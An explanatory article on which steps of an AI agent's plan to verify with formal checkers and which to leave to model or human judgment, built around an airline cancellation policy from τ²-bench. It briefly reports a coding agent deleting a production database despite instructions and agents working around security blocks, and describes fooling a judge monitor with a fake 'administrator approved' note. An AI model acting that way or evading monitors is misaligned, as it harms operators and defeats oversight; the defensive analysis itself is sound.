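# Which steps of an AI agent's plan to check formally and which to leave to judgment

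## What a formal check shows and what a judgment shows

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it look up records, move money, edit files or run code. It works in a sequence of steps, and the people who build or approve it need a way to tell whether each step is right. A program can settle some questions, such as whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, with a simple subtraction. Other questions require someone to read and weigh the details, such as whether a customer's account of a sick child counts as a health reason for cancelling a trip. The two methods give different kinds of assurance, and most longer plans need both.

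### The example: cancelling a flight

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's chat agent to cancel a trip and get the money back. The agent has to

1. look up the booking;
2. compute its age;
3. check whether the customer has flown any part of it;
4. decide whether the customer's stated reason qualifies;
5. cancel the booking;
6. refund the money;
7. explain the outcome.

The written policy for this agent comes from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, a test of customer-service agents in simulated companies. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the conversation to a human. Otherwise it may cancel when at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason. The insurance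 covers health and weather. Before changing anything in the database the agent must also list what it is about to do and get an explicit yes. Leaving the confirmation aside, the rule fits on two lines:

```
may_cancel = not flown and (recent or airline_cancelled
             or business or (insured and reason_covered))
```

Each name on the right is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false. The whole formula is a specification, the formal rule that a checker applies. Somebody has to translate the English policy into that rule, and they can get the translation wrong.

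Five of the six predicates should be available from the airline's database. The policy fixes the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024, so a booking made at 16:10 the day before is 22 hours and 50 minutes old, and `recent` is true. `flown` is harder to check because the policy document describes flights as available, delayed, on time or flying, with no status for a flight that has landed or that the airline has cancelled. Whoever writes the check must find out how the database records those. No column records `reason_covered`, which depends on what the customer wrote and on what "health reasons" means. The other five predicates can combine in 32 ways, and the decision depends on the reason in only one of them, when an insured customer has an older, unflown, non-business booking on a flight that the airline has not cancelled. This count does not measure how often that case occurs.

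Step 5 is a tool call, a structured request to outside software with named arguments, here `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The plan is the sequence of steps that the agent intends, including reasoning, and the trace is the record of the calls, arguments, results and messages that actually occurred. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, in which a plan is a finite list of actions and satisfies a safety rule if the trace it produces does. This definition works well for proofs but less well for a chat, where a realistic plan has branches because the agent cannot know in advance what the customer will answer.

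The simulated airline's software does not enforce the cancellation rule, and the agent's policy includes a warning that the interface "does not check that cancellation rules are met". The software does enforce some other rules. In the original version of the test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the booking tool returns an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for. The designers had therefore already divided the work between program and model, tool by tool.

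### Kinds of checker

A formal check is a deterministic procedure that decides whether a formal object, such as a plan, a tool call or a step of a proof, meets a formal rule. The table lists these checks roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones generally take more work.

| Checker | What it does | What it would decide for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Schema or type check | Compares a call with the tool's declared arguments | Whether the cancel call carries a reservation number in the right format |
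| Interpreter | Runs code and returns the value | Whether the booking is under 24 hours old |
| Rule engine | Applies stored rules to known facts | Whether the rule permits cancelling this booking, given the six predicates |
| SMT solver | Searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that none exist | Whether any possible booking with a flown segment could slip through the rule |
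| Model checker | Explores the states that a modelled system can reach | Whether any branch of the plan reaches the cancel call before the customer's yes |
| Proof assistant | Checks every step of a written proof against a few basic rules of logic | Whether a proof that refunds never exceed payments holds for bookings of any size |

A formal check is stronger the more cases one verdict covers. A verdict from a schema check, an interpreter or a rule engine covers only the current call or booking. For example, the rule gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) is a program that runs before any call that would change the airline database and compares the call and the current records with 16 prohibitions. A solver, a model checker or a proof assistant can cover all bookings or all runs at once, but only after someone has built a formal model of how the airline's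 tools behave.

*MANTRA* (2026) builds such a model from a fixed number of time slots. If step *i* calls a tool, the tool's precondition must hold at slot *i*, and its postcondition constrains slot *i* + 1. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for a run that passes the compliance checks but breaks the model of the tools. If one exists, Z3 returns that run, which an engineer can read. If Z3 finds none, the result covers only runs up to the chosen length.

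Researchers have already tried most of these checkers on written agent policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) lists systems built on Datalog (a language for rule engines), access policies backed by a theorem prover, SMT constraints solved at each call, and a static verifier for Python. The paper's own gate uses none of these and decides in microseconds.

### Soundness, completeness, decidability

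A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the formal rule, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the rule. Neither property is of much use alone, since a checker that refuses every cancellation is sound and one that approves every cancellation is complete. The definitions differ slightly for planners, which are programs that produce plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) calls a planner sound if it produces only valid plans and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

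A question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right yes or no. The cancellation formula is trivially decidable, since checking it takes six truth values and a line of logic. Richer languages lose this property. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) mentions the standard example of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"). This question is only semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't.

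Decidable questions can still take a lot of computation to answer. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) points out that scheduling problems are in general NP-complete and classical planning is PSPACE-complete. Every known general method for solving them can therefore need time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. The checker goes through the actions in order and tests whether each is possible in the state left by the previous ones.

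Only precisely defined questions can be undecidable in this technical sense, and nobody has precisely defined the question of whether a sick child is a covered reason.

### What each verdict is about

A judge here is a language model or a person who decides a question by reading and weighing the evidence. A judge can handle unstructured input, such as a rambling message, a photographed doctor's note, or a complaint that never quite states what went wrong. *PROBE* (2026) used deterministic predicates for 16 of the 20 policies in a simulated flight-booking service, and added a language-model judge during training for the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed. Judges make some errors, and their error rate is unknown until someone measures it.

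A checker checks only the formal objects it receives. If a model reads the customer's message and wrongly sets `reason_covered` to true, the rule engine will correctly apply its rules and approve the cancellation. The software will also execute a bad rule exactly as written, as Yu and colleagues note of gates without judgment.

Errors in formal checks also look different from errors in judgment. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, describes an example of each. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of the remaining flights. These cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708. The scoring program required the text "1628" and failed the run, although the database and all five expected tool actions were right. It would fail every such run until somebody noticed and changed that number. In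 the other example, the LiveMCPBench benchmark, a model wrote the scoring criteria and a model applied them. Both steps involved some randomness, and the verdicts were unstable, which no single edit would fix.

### Propose and check

Agent builders often combine the two methods in a loop where a model proposes an answer, a separate checker tests it, and the model tries again if it fails. Kambhampati and colleagues described an influential version for planning, called LLM-Modulo, in a 2024 paper. They argued that language models can neither plan nor verify their own plans, so in their design the model guesses at plans and checkers outside the model provide the guarantees.

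The model drafts a plan, and translation modules, often language models too, put it into the notation each critic needs. Hard critics then test the plan's correctness by checking whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, whether the timings fit, and whether the plan stays within its resources. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess style, how easily a person could follow the plan, and how well it fits the user's preferences. A controller merges the objections into a new prompt, which can be as short as "No, try again" or can list every fault. When all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. People don't take part in the repeated drafting and checking. Experts help build the critics' models once per domain, and the user fills gaps in the request once per problem.

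The hard critics alone make this arrangement sound, but whether it is complete depends on whether the model ever generates a good plan. On the group's block-stacking puzzles, with a plan validator called VAL as the critic, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds. When the group disguised the names of objects and actions, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a valid plan.

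Gundawar and colleagues ran the first extensive test, with up to ten rounds per problem and a format critic that first caught output the other critics could not parse. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.3% to 23.9% on a travel-planning benchmark and from 3.4% to 40% on multi-city itineraries. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so any plan the system returned was bound to score as correct, but it had no valid plan to return for roughly three in four problems on the travel-planning benchmark. Gundawar and colleagues describe every output as guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what that code checks, not whether a traveller would have liked the trip.

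The 2024 view of what models can do is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave frontier models 360 new planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest classical planner solved 234; GPT-3.5 had solved none. The researchers still checked every plan with VAL and discarded the ones that failed. That seems right, since a good success rate is weak evidence that the particular plan about to run is valid.

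For the airline, the division into hard and soft critics leaves out the case of the sick child. A hard critic can apply the cancellation formula, and a soft critic can comment on the tone of the closing message. The sick child's case is a question of correctness, and money depends on the answer, but no sound critic for it exists. Kambhampati and colleagues come closest to this problem when they compare their framework to NASA mission planning, in which human and automated critics each certify only that they have no objection.

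### The τ-bench family

Much of the evidence on checking agents comes from a line of benchmarks that the company Sierra began with τ-bench in 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. The airline section has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the retail section has 115 tasks. The airline rules are arbitrary, so an agent can't work them out from common sense. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks.

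Scoring is a formal check. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any required information. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the policy and the customer together allow only one outcome, however the conversation goes. They acknowledge that a full score "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. For example, an agent that cancels an eligible booking without waiting for the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but the database still ends in the correct state.

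The benchmark also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways of choosing *k* runs. The reported score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 0.21. On retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 below 25%.

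τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, corrected the older tasks, and allowed further criteria, such as required tool calls and plain-language statements about the conversation. The simulated customer remains a weak point. Reviewing 100 airline conversations, annotators working with Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 47, and in 13 the error made the task impossible for the agent.

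Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and the company reports that text agents with reasoning score about 85%. GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks in 2024, but on a different set of questions, so the gap between the two figures reflects both better agents and better answer keys.

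## Which requirements a checker can decide

A written policy usually mixes rules that software can decide with rules that it can't, sometimes within one sentence. Whoever divides the work has to take the policy apart and sort each requirement separately. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Can software compute every predicate in the rule from recorded data?
2. If someone violates the rule, is there a definite step at which the violation happens?
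3. Can software stop that step before it takes effect?
4. Would the people who apply the rule agree on what its words mean?

If all four answers are yes, a checker can decide the requirement and prevent violations. The 24-hour rule for cancellations passes, because the booking time is in the database, a violation would happen at the cancel call, and software can refuse that call. The predicate `reason_covered` fails on the first and fourth questions.

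A checker cannot prevent violations of other rules because they result from time passing or from actions it does not control. The original airline policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), promises that refunds reach the original payment method in five to seven business days. A refund that is still missing three days after a cancellation does not violate this rule. If it is missing on the eighth business day, the rule has been violated, but the agent took no step that software could have refused. Software that screens the agent's calls also cannot stop the customers in τ²-bench's telecom tasks from using their own tools.

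A rule can also be open to dispute even when it depends only on recorded data. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes two sentences from the airline policy. One prohibits changes to basic economy flights, and the other allows any reservation, including basic economy, to change cabin if the flights stay the same. The database holds every relevant fact, but the two sentences don't settle whether a customer may upgrade from basic economy to economy and then change the flights. Somebody at the airline has to choose an interpretation before a checker can apply the rule.

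### What a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out the mathematics behind the first three questions. The running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three policies. It may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. It may not transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day. It may not send anything after the user revokes its access.

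The revocation policy needs one stored bit, which software sets at revocation and checks before every later message. The transfer cap needs a running total for each recipient each day. If the cap is $500 and a recipient has already received $450 that day, software can refuse a $60 transfer because it would bring the total to $510. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new total at any time.

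Half of the email policy works the same way, because software can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. Whether the message contains personal data isn't recorded anywhere, so a fallible judge has to read the text. For example, a message can identify someone by job and village without giving a name.

Ray's results concern gates. A gate is a runtime monitor, software outside the model that examines each proposed action and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. A gate is sound if it never lets a violation through, whatever sequence of actions is proposed. It is transparent if it never interferes with a compliant sequence of proposals.

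Ray first assumes that every predicate comes from an oracle, meaning that its value is always right. Theorem 1 then gives the exact conditions under which a deterministic gate can enforce a policy both soundly and transparently:

- The policy must be a safety property. Every violation has happened by some definite step, and nothing that comes later can repair it.
- The gate's memory, made up of stored values and counters, must be enough to tell histories that comply so far from histories that don't.

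If a policy meets both conditions, the gate can track the history and refuse exactly those steps that would complete a violation. For the converse, suppose that some endless sequence of actions violates the policy without the violation becoming certain at any step. After each step, the history could still continue without a violation, so a transparent gate has to allow every step, and therefore the whole violation.

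The theorem assumes that the gate checks every action before it takes effect and that a blocked action has no outside effect. It does not account for how the agent reacts when an action is blocked.

Analysing a set of rules in advance can be harder than applying it. The most basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything. Theorem 6 shows that this question is undecidable if the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Theorem 7 describes a smaller language in which the question is decidable, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. In that language, counters only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, and the total for one recipient never affects another's. The transfer cap and the revocation policy fit this language, but a rule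 that refunds may never exceed payments does not, because it compares two running totals. A gate can still apply that rule to each refund with one comparison, but Theorem 7 no longer guarantees that the rule set can be analysed automatically.

### Obligations to act later

Ray's example of a policy that no gate can enforce is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, since the confirmation may still come. If none comes, the money has already gone, and the gate could not have detected the violation at any point. An older class of monitors, called edit automata, can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but only where the payment can wait.

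Cancelling a booking and then refunding the money has the same form. After the cancel call has gone through, a gate can refuse further calls, but it cannot make the agent issue the refund. Designers of access-control systems have dealt with such duties, called obligations, for decades. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the component that approves an access also returns any obligation attached to it, and the component that enforces the decision carries out the obligation. For the airline, the software that executes the cancellation, not the model, would issue the refund. This can still fail if the process responsible for the action lacks the permissions to perform it.

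Another remedy is to check the whole plan before it runs, to confirm that every branch with a cancellation also has a refund. A deadline also helps because it lets software raise an alarm when a refund is late, although by then the airline has already broken its promise.

### When a judge supplies a predicate

The oracle assumption fails for the email policy. Ray models the judge as a score for how likely an action is to violate the policy, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Such a gate can miss a violation or block a harmless action. Theorem 2 applies to a single decision under fixed conditions. For each miss rate the designer will tolerate, the information the judge has determines the lowest achievable rate of false blocks. No decision rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can achieve a lower rate.

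Showing a judge model where an instruction came from can greatly improve its risk scores. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. Nobody could tell the two apart from the call alone. When the judge also saw the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

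The chance that a gate misses at least one violation grows with the number the agent attempts. If the gate misses each violation independently with probability β, and the agent attempts one at each of *H* steps, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a 2% miss rate and 20 attempts, that is about 33%.

Theorem 4 still provides a weaker guarantee through conformal calibration, a statistical method for setting a threshold from examples. The designer collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them, and chooses a target δ for the share of runs that may contain a violation. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)δ/*H*, rounded down, counting from the lowest. The expected share of unsafe runs is then at most δ for any distribution of scores, provided that future violations are exchangeable with the collected ones, which roughly means that they come from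 the same source. Because the guarantee is an average over runs and calibration samples, it does not ensure that the particular email the agent is about to send is safe.

With a target of 5%, the method also needs at least 19 known violations for a single step and at least 139 for seven steps. With fewer, the position rounds down to zero and the gate blocks everything, which meets the target but is useless. Calibrating on whole runs instead of single steps removes the factor *H* but requires a sample of comparable runs.

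Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack. At a target of 5%, every judge's gate blocked everything, because calibration used only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. At 10%, a gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The judges saw only the instructions, not the history of a run, so these results are better evidence of how many harmless instructions a gate can block when it is calibrated on little data than of how well a judge would perform in use.

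An attacker can invalidate the calibration by changing what the judge reads. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η, the bound in Theorem 5 weakens from δ to δ + *H*η. In one experiment, Ray appended a fixed 16-token note to the text the judge reads, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. The transfer cap and the revocation policy would be unaffected, because neither check reads that text. Similarly, in one τ²-bench airline task, a customer whose booking is more than 24 hours old insists that the cancellation has already been approved, but a check that calculates the booking's age from its timestamp gives the same result whatever the customer claims.

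Refusals also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems whose logs look identical until a gate blocks a proposal. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Logs from an agent without a gate are therefore not enough to determine the downsides of adding one. Theorem 3 gives a way to find the best possible trade-off between risk and blocked compliant proposals by linear programming, given a small, fully specified model of the agent and its surroundings. In a two-step example with a 5% risk limit, the best gate with a memory of its earlier decisions blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, while the best gate with fixed thresholds blocked 1.14.

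Nobody has such a model for a real agent, so Ray reran a small agent 949 times under attack, with and without a gate. The stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate paired comparison of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it.

### How many written requirements pass

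The theory gives the conditions but not how often real requirements meet them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, starting with 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no policy and 19 gave it only broad goals, such as keeping the highest level of discretion. Only five had concrete rules for the agent as a whole, and four of those were about customer service.

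The group used two of the five, the τ²-bench airline policy and CAR-bench, which covers an in-car voice assistant. For a third domain, they had language models write a policy for MedAgentBench, a test with electronic medical records. They treated each sentence as a possible requirement and set aside those that only gave information or did not concern the agent's behaviour. For each of the rest, they decided by hand whether a deterministic mechanism could guarantee it.

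| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench (model-written) | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The total depends heavily on the medical policy, which no hospital wrote. Without it, the share would be 86%. The count also covers only policies already written as concrete rules, and it weights every sentence equally, regardless of how often the rule applies or how serious a violation would be.

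Simple mechanisms did most of the work. Hong and colleagues considered six:

- API validation, which compares a call's arguments with the records before the tool runs
- schema constraints on the form of the model's output
- confirmation prompts that the software issues itself
- fixed templates for messages to the user
- temporal logic, for rules about the order of events
- information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go

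API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements, 65% of the car requirements and 47% of the medical ones. Only five of the 93 requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, an earlier paper by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, offers similar evidence. It compiled policy documents into guard code for each tool and demonstrated the method on the τ-bench airline domain.

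Even simple validation may require changes to the tools. The airline's cancel tool takes only a reservation number, so a checker has no user ID with which to confirm that the booking belongs to the customer. Hong and colleagues added a user ID to that call and made similar additions to five of the airline's other 15 tools.

The requirements that no mechanism could guarantee fell into four groups. The first concerned manner, such as keeping a neutral tone. The second forbade the agent to state anything that had not come from the user or the tools. The third prescribed a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. These steps are questions in a conversation, so software can't check their order as easily as it can check the order of tool calls. The fourth needed common sense, for instance to decide whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation.

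It is unclear how far another team would agree with the labels. Hong and colleagues discussed the doubtful sentences together or tried to build the guardrail, and they published their labels. They report an agreement score for the earlier screening of papers, but none for enforceability. Some labels also depend on what the designer may change. Hong and colleagues counted the customer's explicit confirmation, which *PROBE* left to a judge, as enforceable because the software can ask the question itself and record the answer. They also counted ten medical requirements as enforceable, such as the right dosage units for each drug. They lacked the medical knowledge to implement these, but reasoned that an expert could probably list them.

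Rewording a requirement can also make it checkable. For example, a checker could decide the compensation rule if it were reworded to block the compensation tool until the customer has used the word "compensation". But that is a different rule, because it would block the tool for a customer who writes "you owe me something for this delay" and allow it for one who writes "I don't want compensation".

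### Clear rules and hard enforcement

Baracaldo sorts policies along two scales, from fuzzy to concrete in their definition and from soft to hard in their enforcement. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement depends on a model. The unit on her chart is a policy together with a mechanism, and she describes four regions:

- Deterministic: a concrete rule with a hard mechanism, such as removing social security numbers by pattern matching.
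- Stochastic: a fuzzy rule with a soft mechanism, such as steering a model away from flattery. Baracaldo accepts this where nothing better exists.
- Semi-stochastic: software splits an instruction into small tasks for a model, checks each result and repeats the ones that fail.
- "Pretty Please": a concrete rule for which a hard mechanism exists, but where the builder only asks the model to obey.

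Her main example of the last region is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. She also puts τ-bench there, because the agent receives its policy only as a prompt. That description is fair, though a benchmark that measures whether agents follow rules has a good reason not to enforce them, which an airline would not have.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, with the airline policy in the prompt and no guardrails, GPT-4o violated at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. Guardrails made such violations impossible by construction. With them, the share of tasks completed rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, though neither change was statistically significant. Newer models may well break fewer rules, but without guardrails they can still break some.

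Baracaldo's two scales leave out time. A requirement to issue a refund within seven business days is concrete, and software can check it exactly, but no gate can enforce it by blocking actions. The chart is most useful for finding concrete rules that nobody has enforced, and it should be used with the second and third sorting questions.

### Sorting the airline's rules

The table applies the four questions to eight requirements from versions of the airline policy.

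| Requirement | From records | Needs judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel if the customer booked within 24 hours | Booking time, current time | Nothing | Formal check before the cancel call |
| Cancel an older economy booking if the insurance covers the reason | Cabin, insurance | Whether the reason concerns health or weather | Mixed |
| Change the database only after an explicit yes | A click, if the interface has a confirm button | The customer's reply, if it is free text | Formal or judged, depending on the interface |
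| Keep the flights on a basic economy booking unchanged | Cabin, old and new flights | Nothing, once the airline settles the upgrade question | Formal check before the update call |
| Give a $50 certificate per passenger for a delay | Delay, membership, insurance, cabin, passengers, changes to the booking | Whether the customer complained and asked for compensation | Mixed |
| Refund to the original payment method in 5 to 7 business days | Payment method, dates | Nothing | Formal check on the destination; alarm for the deadline |
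| Refuse an ineligible cancellation and explain the specific reasons | Which conditions failed | Whether the explanation is clear | Mixed |
| State nothing that did not come from the customer or the tools | The conversation and tool results | Whether they support each statement | Judged |

The result in the second row depends on which version of the policy applies. The original allows an insured customer to cancel an economy ticket if "the condition is met", and the newer wording in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* requires that the insurance cover the reason. The version in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) requires only that the customer bought insurance. Under that wording, a database lookup can decide every case without any judgment, but the airline would also have to cancel for an insured customer who changed their mind.

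The seventh row comes from *EDGEGEN* (2026), a method for generating difficult test cases for agents. The formal rule determines the refusal and can also supply much of the explanation, since the software that found the booking ineligible can list the failed conditions in a fixed message. A judge then only has to decide whether the customer needs more than that message.

In the fifth row, two judged predicates feed a formal condition. Following the original wording, the rule for the certificate is

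```
may_give = complained and asked and delayed
           and changed_or_cancelled
           and (silver_or_gold or insured or business)
```

and the amount is $50 times the number of passengers. A model or a person supplies `complained` and `asked`, and software looks up the rest and does the multiplication. Because "and" joins the judged predicates to the recorded ones, a judge who wrongly sets both to true can release money only to an eligible customer with a delayed flight and a changed or cancelled booking. For a family of four, the software will issue at most $200, however persuasive the messages were. The same mistake about `reason_covered` costs more, because it releases a refund of the whole fare, although only to customers who have insurance.

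## Which checkable steps are worth a formal rule

A requirement can pass all four sorting questions and still not deserve a formal rule. Someone has to write the rule, test it and rewrite it when the policy changes, and a judge may already decide the question well enough. Whether the effort pays depends on

- the cost of a wrong acceptance, such as a refund the airline did not owe
- the cost of a wrong block, such as a second conversation with an annoyed customer
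- whether anyone can undo the action, which makes a wrong acceptance cheaper
- the number of requests the rule will decide
- how often the written policy changes
- the labour of writing, testing and maintaining the rule.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. An airline receives 10,000 cancellation requests a month, and 4% of them violate its policy. It uses the policy wording that lets any insured customer cancel, so every case can be decided from its records. A judge misses 5% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the valid requests. A formal rule with some encoding defects misses 0.5% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the valid requests. A missed violation costs $200, a wrong block costs $5, and the formal rule costs $800 to write.

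Of the 10,000 requests, 400 are violations and 9,600 are valid. The judge misses 20 violations, which costs $4,000, and blocks 192 valid requests, which costs $960, for a total of $4,960 a month. The formal rule misses 2 violations ($400) and blocks 48 valid requests ($240), for a total of $640. In general, the saving per request is

```
saving = v × (judge_miss − rule_miss) × cost_of_miss
       + (1 − v) × (judge_block − rule_block) × cost_of_block
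```

where `v` is the share of requests that break the rule. Here it comes to 36 cents from fewer misses and 7.2 cents from fewer wrong blocks. At 43.2 cents a request, the rule has repaid its $800 after about 1,850 requests, or less than six days.

| Situation | Judge's monthly losses | Rule's monthly losses | Cost of writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4,960 | $640 | $800 once | Rule pays after 1,850 requests |
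| 100 requests a month | $50 | $6 | $800 once | Rule pays after 18 to 19 months |
| 1,000 requests a month, policy changes monthly | $496 | $64 | $800 a month | Judge is cheaper by $368 a month |
| Refund can be reversed, so a miss costs $10 | $1,160 | $260 | $800 once | Rule pays after 8,900 requests |
| Reversible, 5,000 requests, policy changes monthly | $580 | $130 | $800 a month | Judge is cheaper by $350 a month |

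Reversibility alone does not make the judge cheaper at 10,000 requests a month, because the rule still blocks fewer valid customers. The example leaves out the cost of running either check. At one cent per request, the judge would cost another $100 a month.

The least certain input is the rule's error rate. If the rule missed 5.9% of violations instead of 0.5%, its monthly losses would equal the judge's. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested a set of rules for file operations, checked by the proof assistant Lean. The rules blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, against 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked no harmless actions. The other unsafe actions got through because the rules' predicates did not cover them. A cancellation rule that missed a third of violations would cost the airline more than $26,000 a month. That miss rate may not apply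 to ordinary ineligible requests, which differ from injected attacks, but an airline should test its rule on known violations before assuming 0.5%.

### Labour, upkeep and blocked work

Coding agents can now draft rules very cheaply. For *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules at the operating-system level, a coding agent translated 607 written policies for $0.028 each. *ActPlane* estimates that an engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. At $11, the airline's rule would pay for itself after 26 requests. However, most of the 607 policies had a simple structure, and human annotators reviewed only a random sample of 100.

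Testing a formal rule takes more work than its first draft suggests. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) covers 24 sinks, the points where an agent's output takes effect. Covering them required rules for 149 fields and 141 tests of the validators, or about six fields and six tests per sink.

Formal rules also need repeated maintenance. Domain experts usually have to inspect and edit a formally encoded policy by hand to repair it, according to *PolicyBank* (2026). *VEPA* (2026) describes every update as a trade-off between fixing new failures and preserving the cases the rules already handle correctly. In practice, many rules stay unchanged. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 11 of 14 policy layers in production systems were set before deployment, and notes that such policies become outdated as agents gain tools. For example,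 a new tool for changing a passenger's name could open a way around an old cancellation rule.

A wrong block can cost far more than $5 when the agent keeps working around it. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy, and the median cost of a run roughly tripled on the two tasks it sampled most deeply. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where the policy broke the known reference solution, but barely changed on the others. A designer can therefore test a proposed rule cheaply by replaying known good solutions against it before any agent runs under it.

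Timing determines whether a check can prevent the loss at all. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied a verifier that reads the end of a τ²-bench conversation after the agent has finished. A rejection at that point can leave refunds and cancellations in place. They also give a formula for the loss per wrong acceptance at which an added component breaks even:

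```
break_even_loss = (added_cost − value_of_success × gain_in_success)
                  / reduction_in_wrong_acceptances
```

A component that also helps the agent finish more tasks is therefore worth using even when a bad result would lose less money. The formula counts a rejected bad result as a loss avoided, which overstates the benefit if the money has already been sent.

The harm an error causes also varies between requests under the same rule. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The paper proves that, as the stakes rise, the best decision can move from proceeding, to checking first, to declining without a check.

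Suppose, again hypothetically, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, and not shipping costs $20. Under their model, the agent should ship unchecked if a misdelivery would cost less than about $51, check first between $51 and $1,540, and decline above that. If a misdelivery would cost less than $40, even a free check is worthless, because an address that fails it is still only 50% likely to be wrong. The expected loss from shipping stays under $20, so the agent would ship anyway. Above $1,540, even a confirmed address leaves too much risk to justify the check. The airline knows every fare in advance, so software could use the same reasoning to send expensive refunds to a more careful judge.

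### Why cheap checks come first

Suppose a request must pass two checks, A and B. If A runs first, the average cost per request is A's cost plus B's cost times the fraction of requests that pass A. If the checks reject requests independently, it is cheaper to start with the check that has the lower ratio of cost to rejection rate. For example, a database lookup that costs a hundredth of a cent should run before a one-cent model call that rejects 6% of requests, provided the lookup rejects more than 0.06%.

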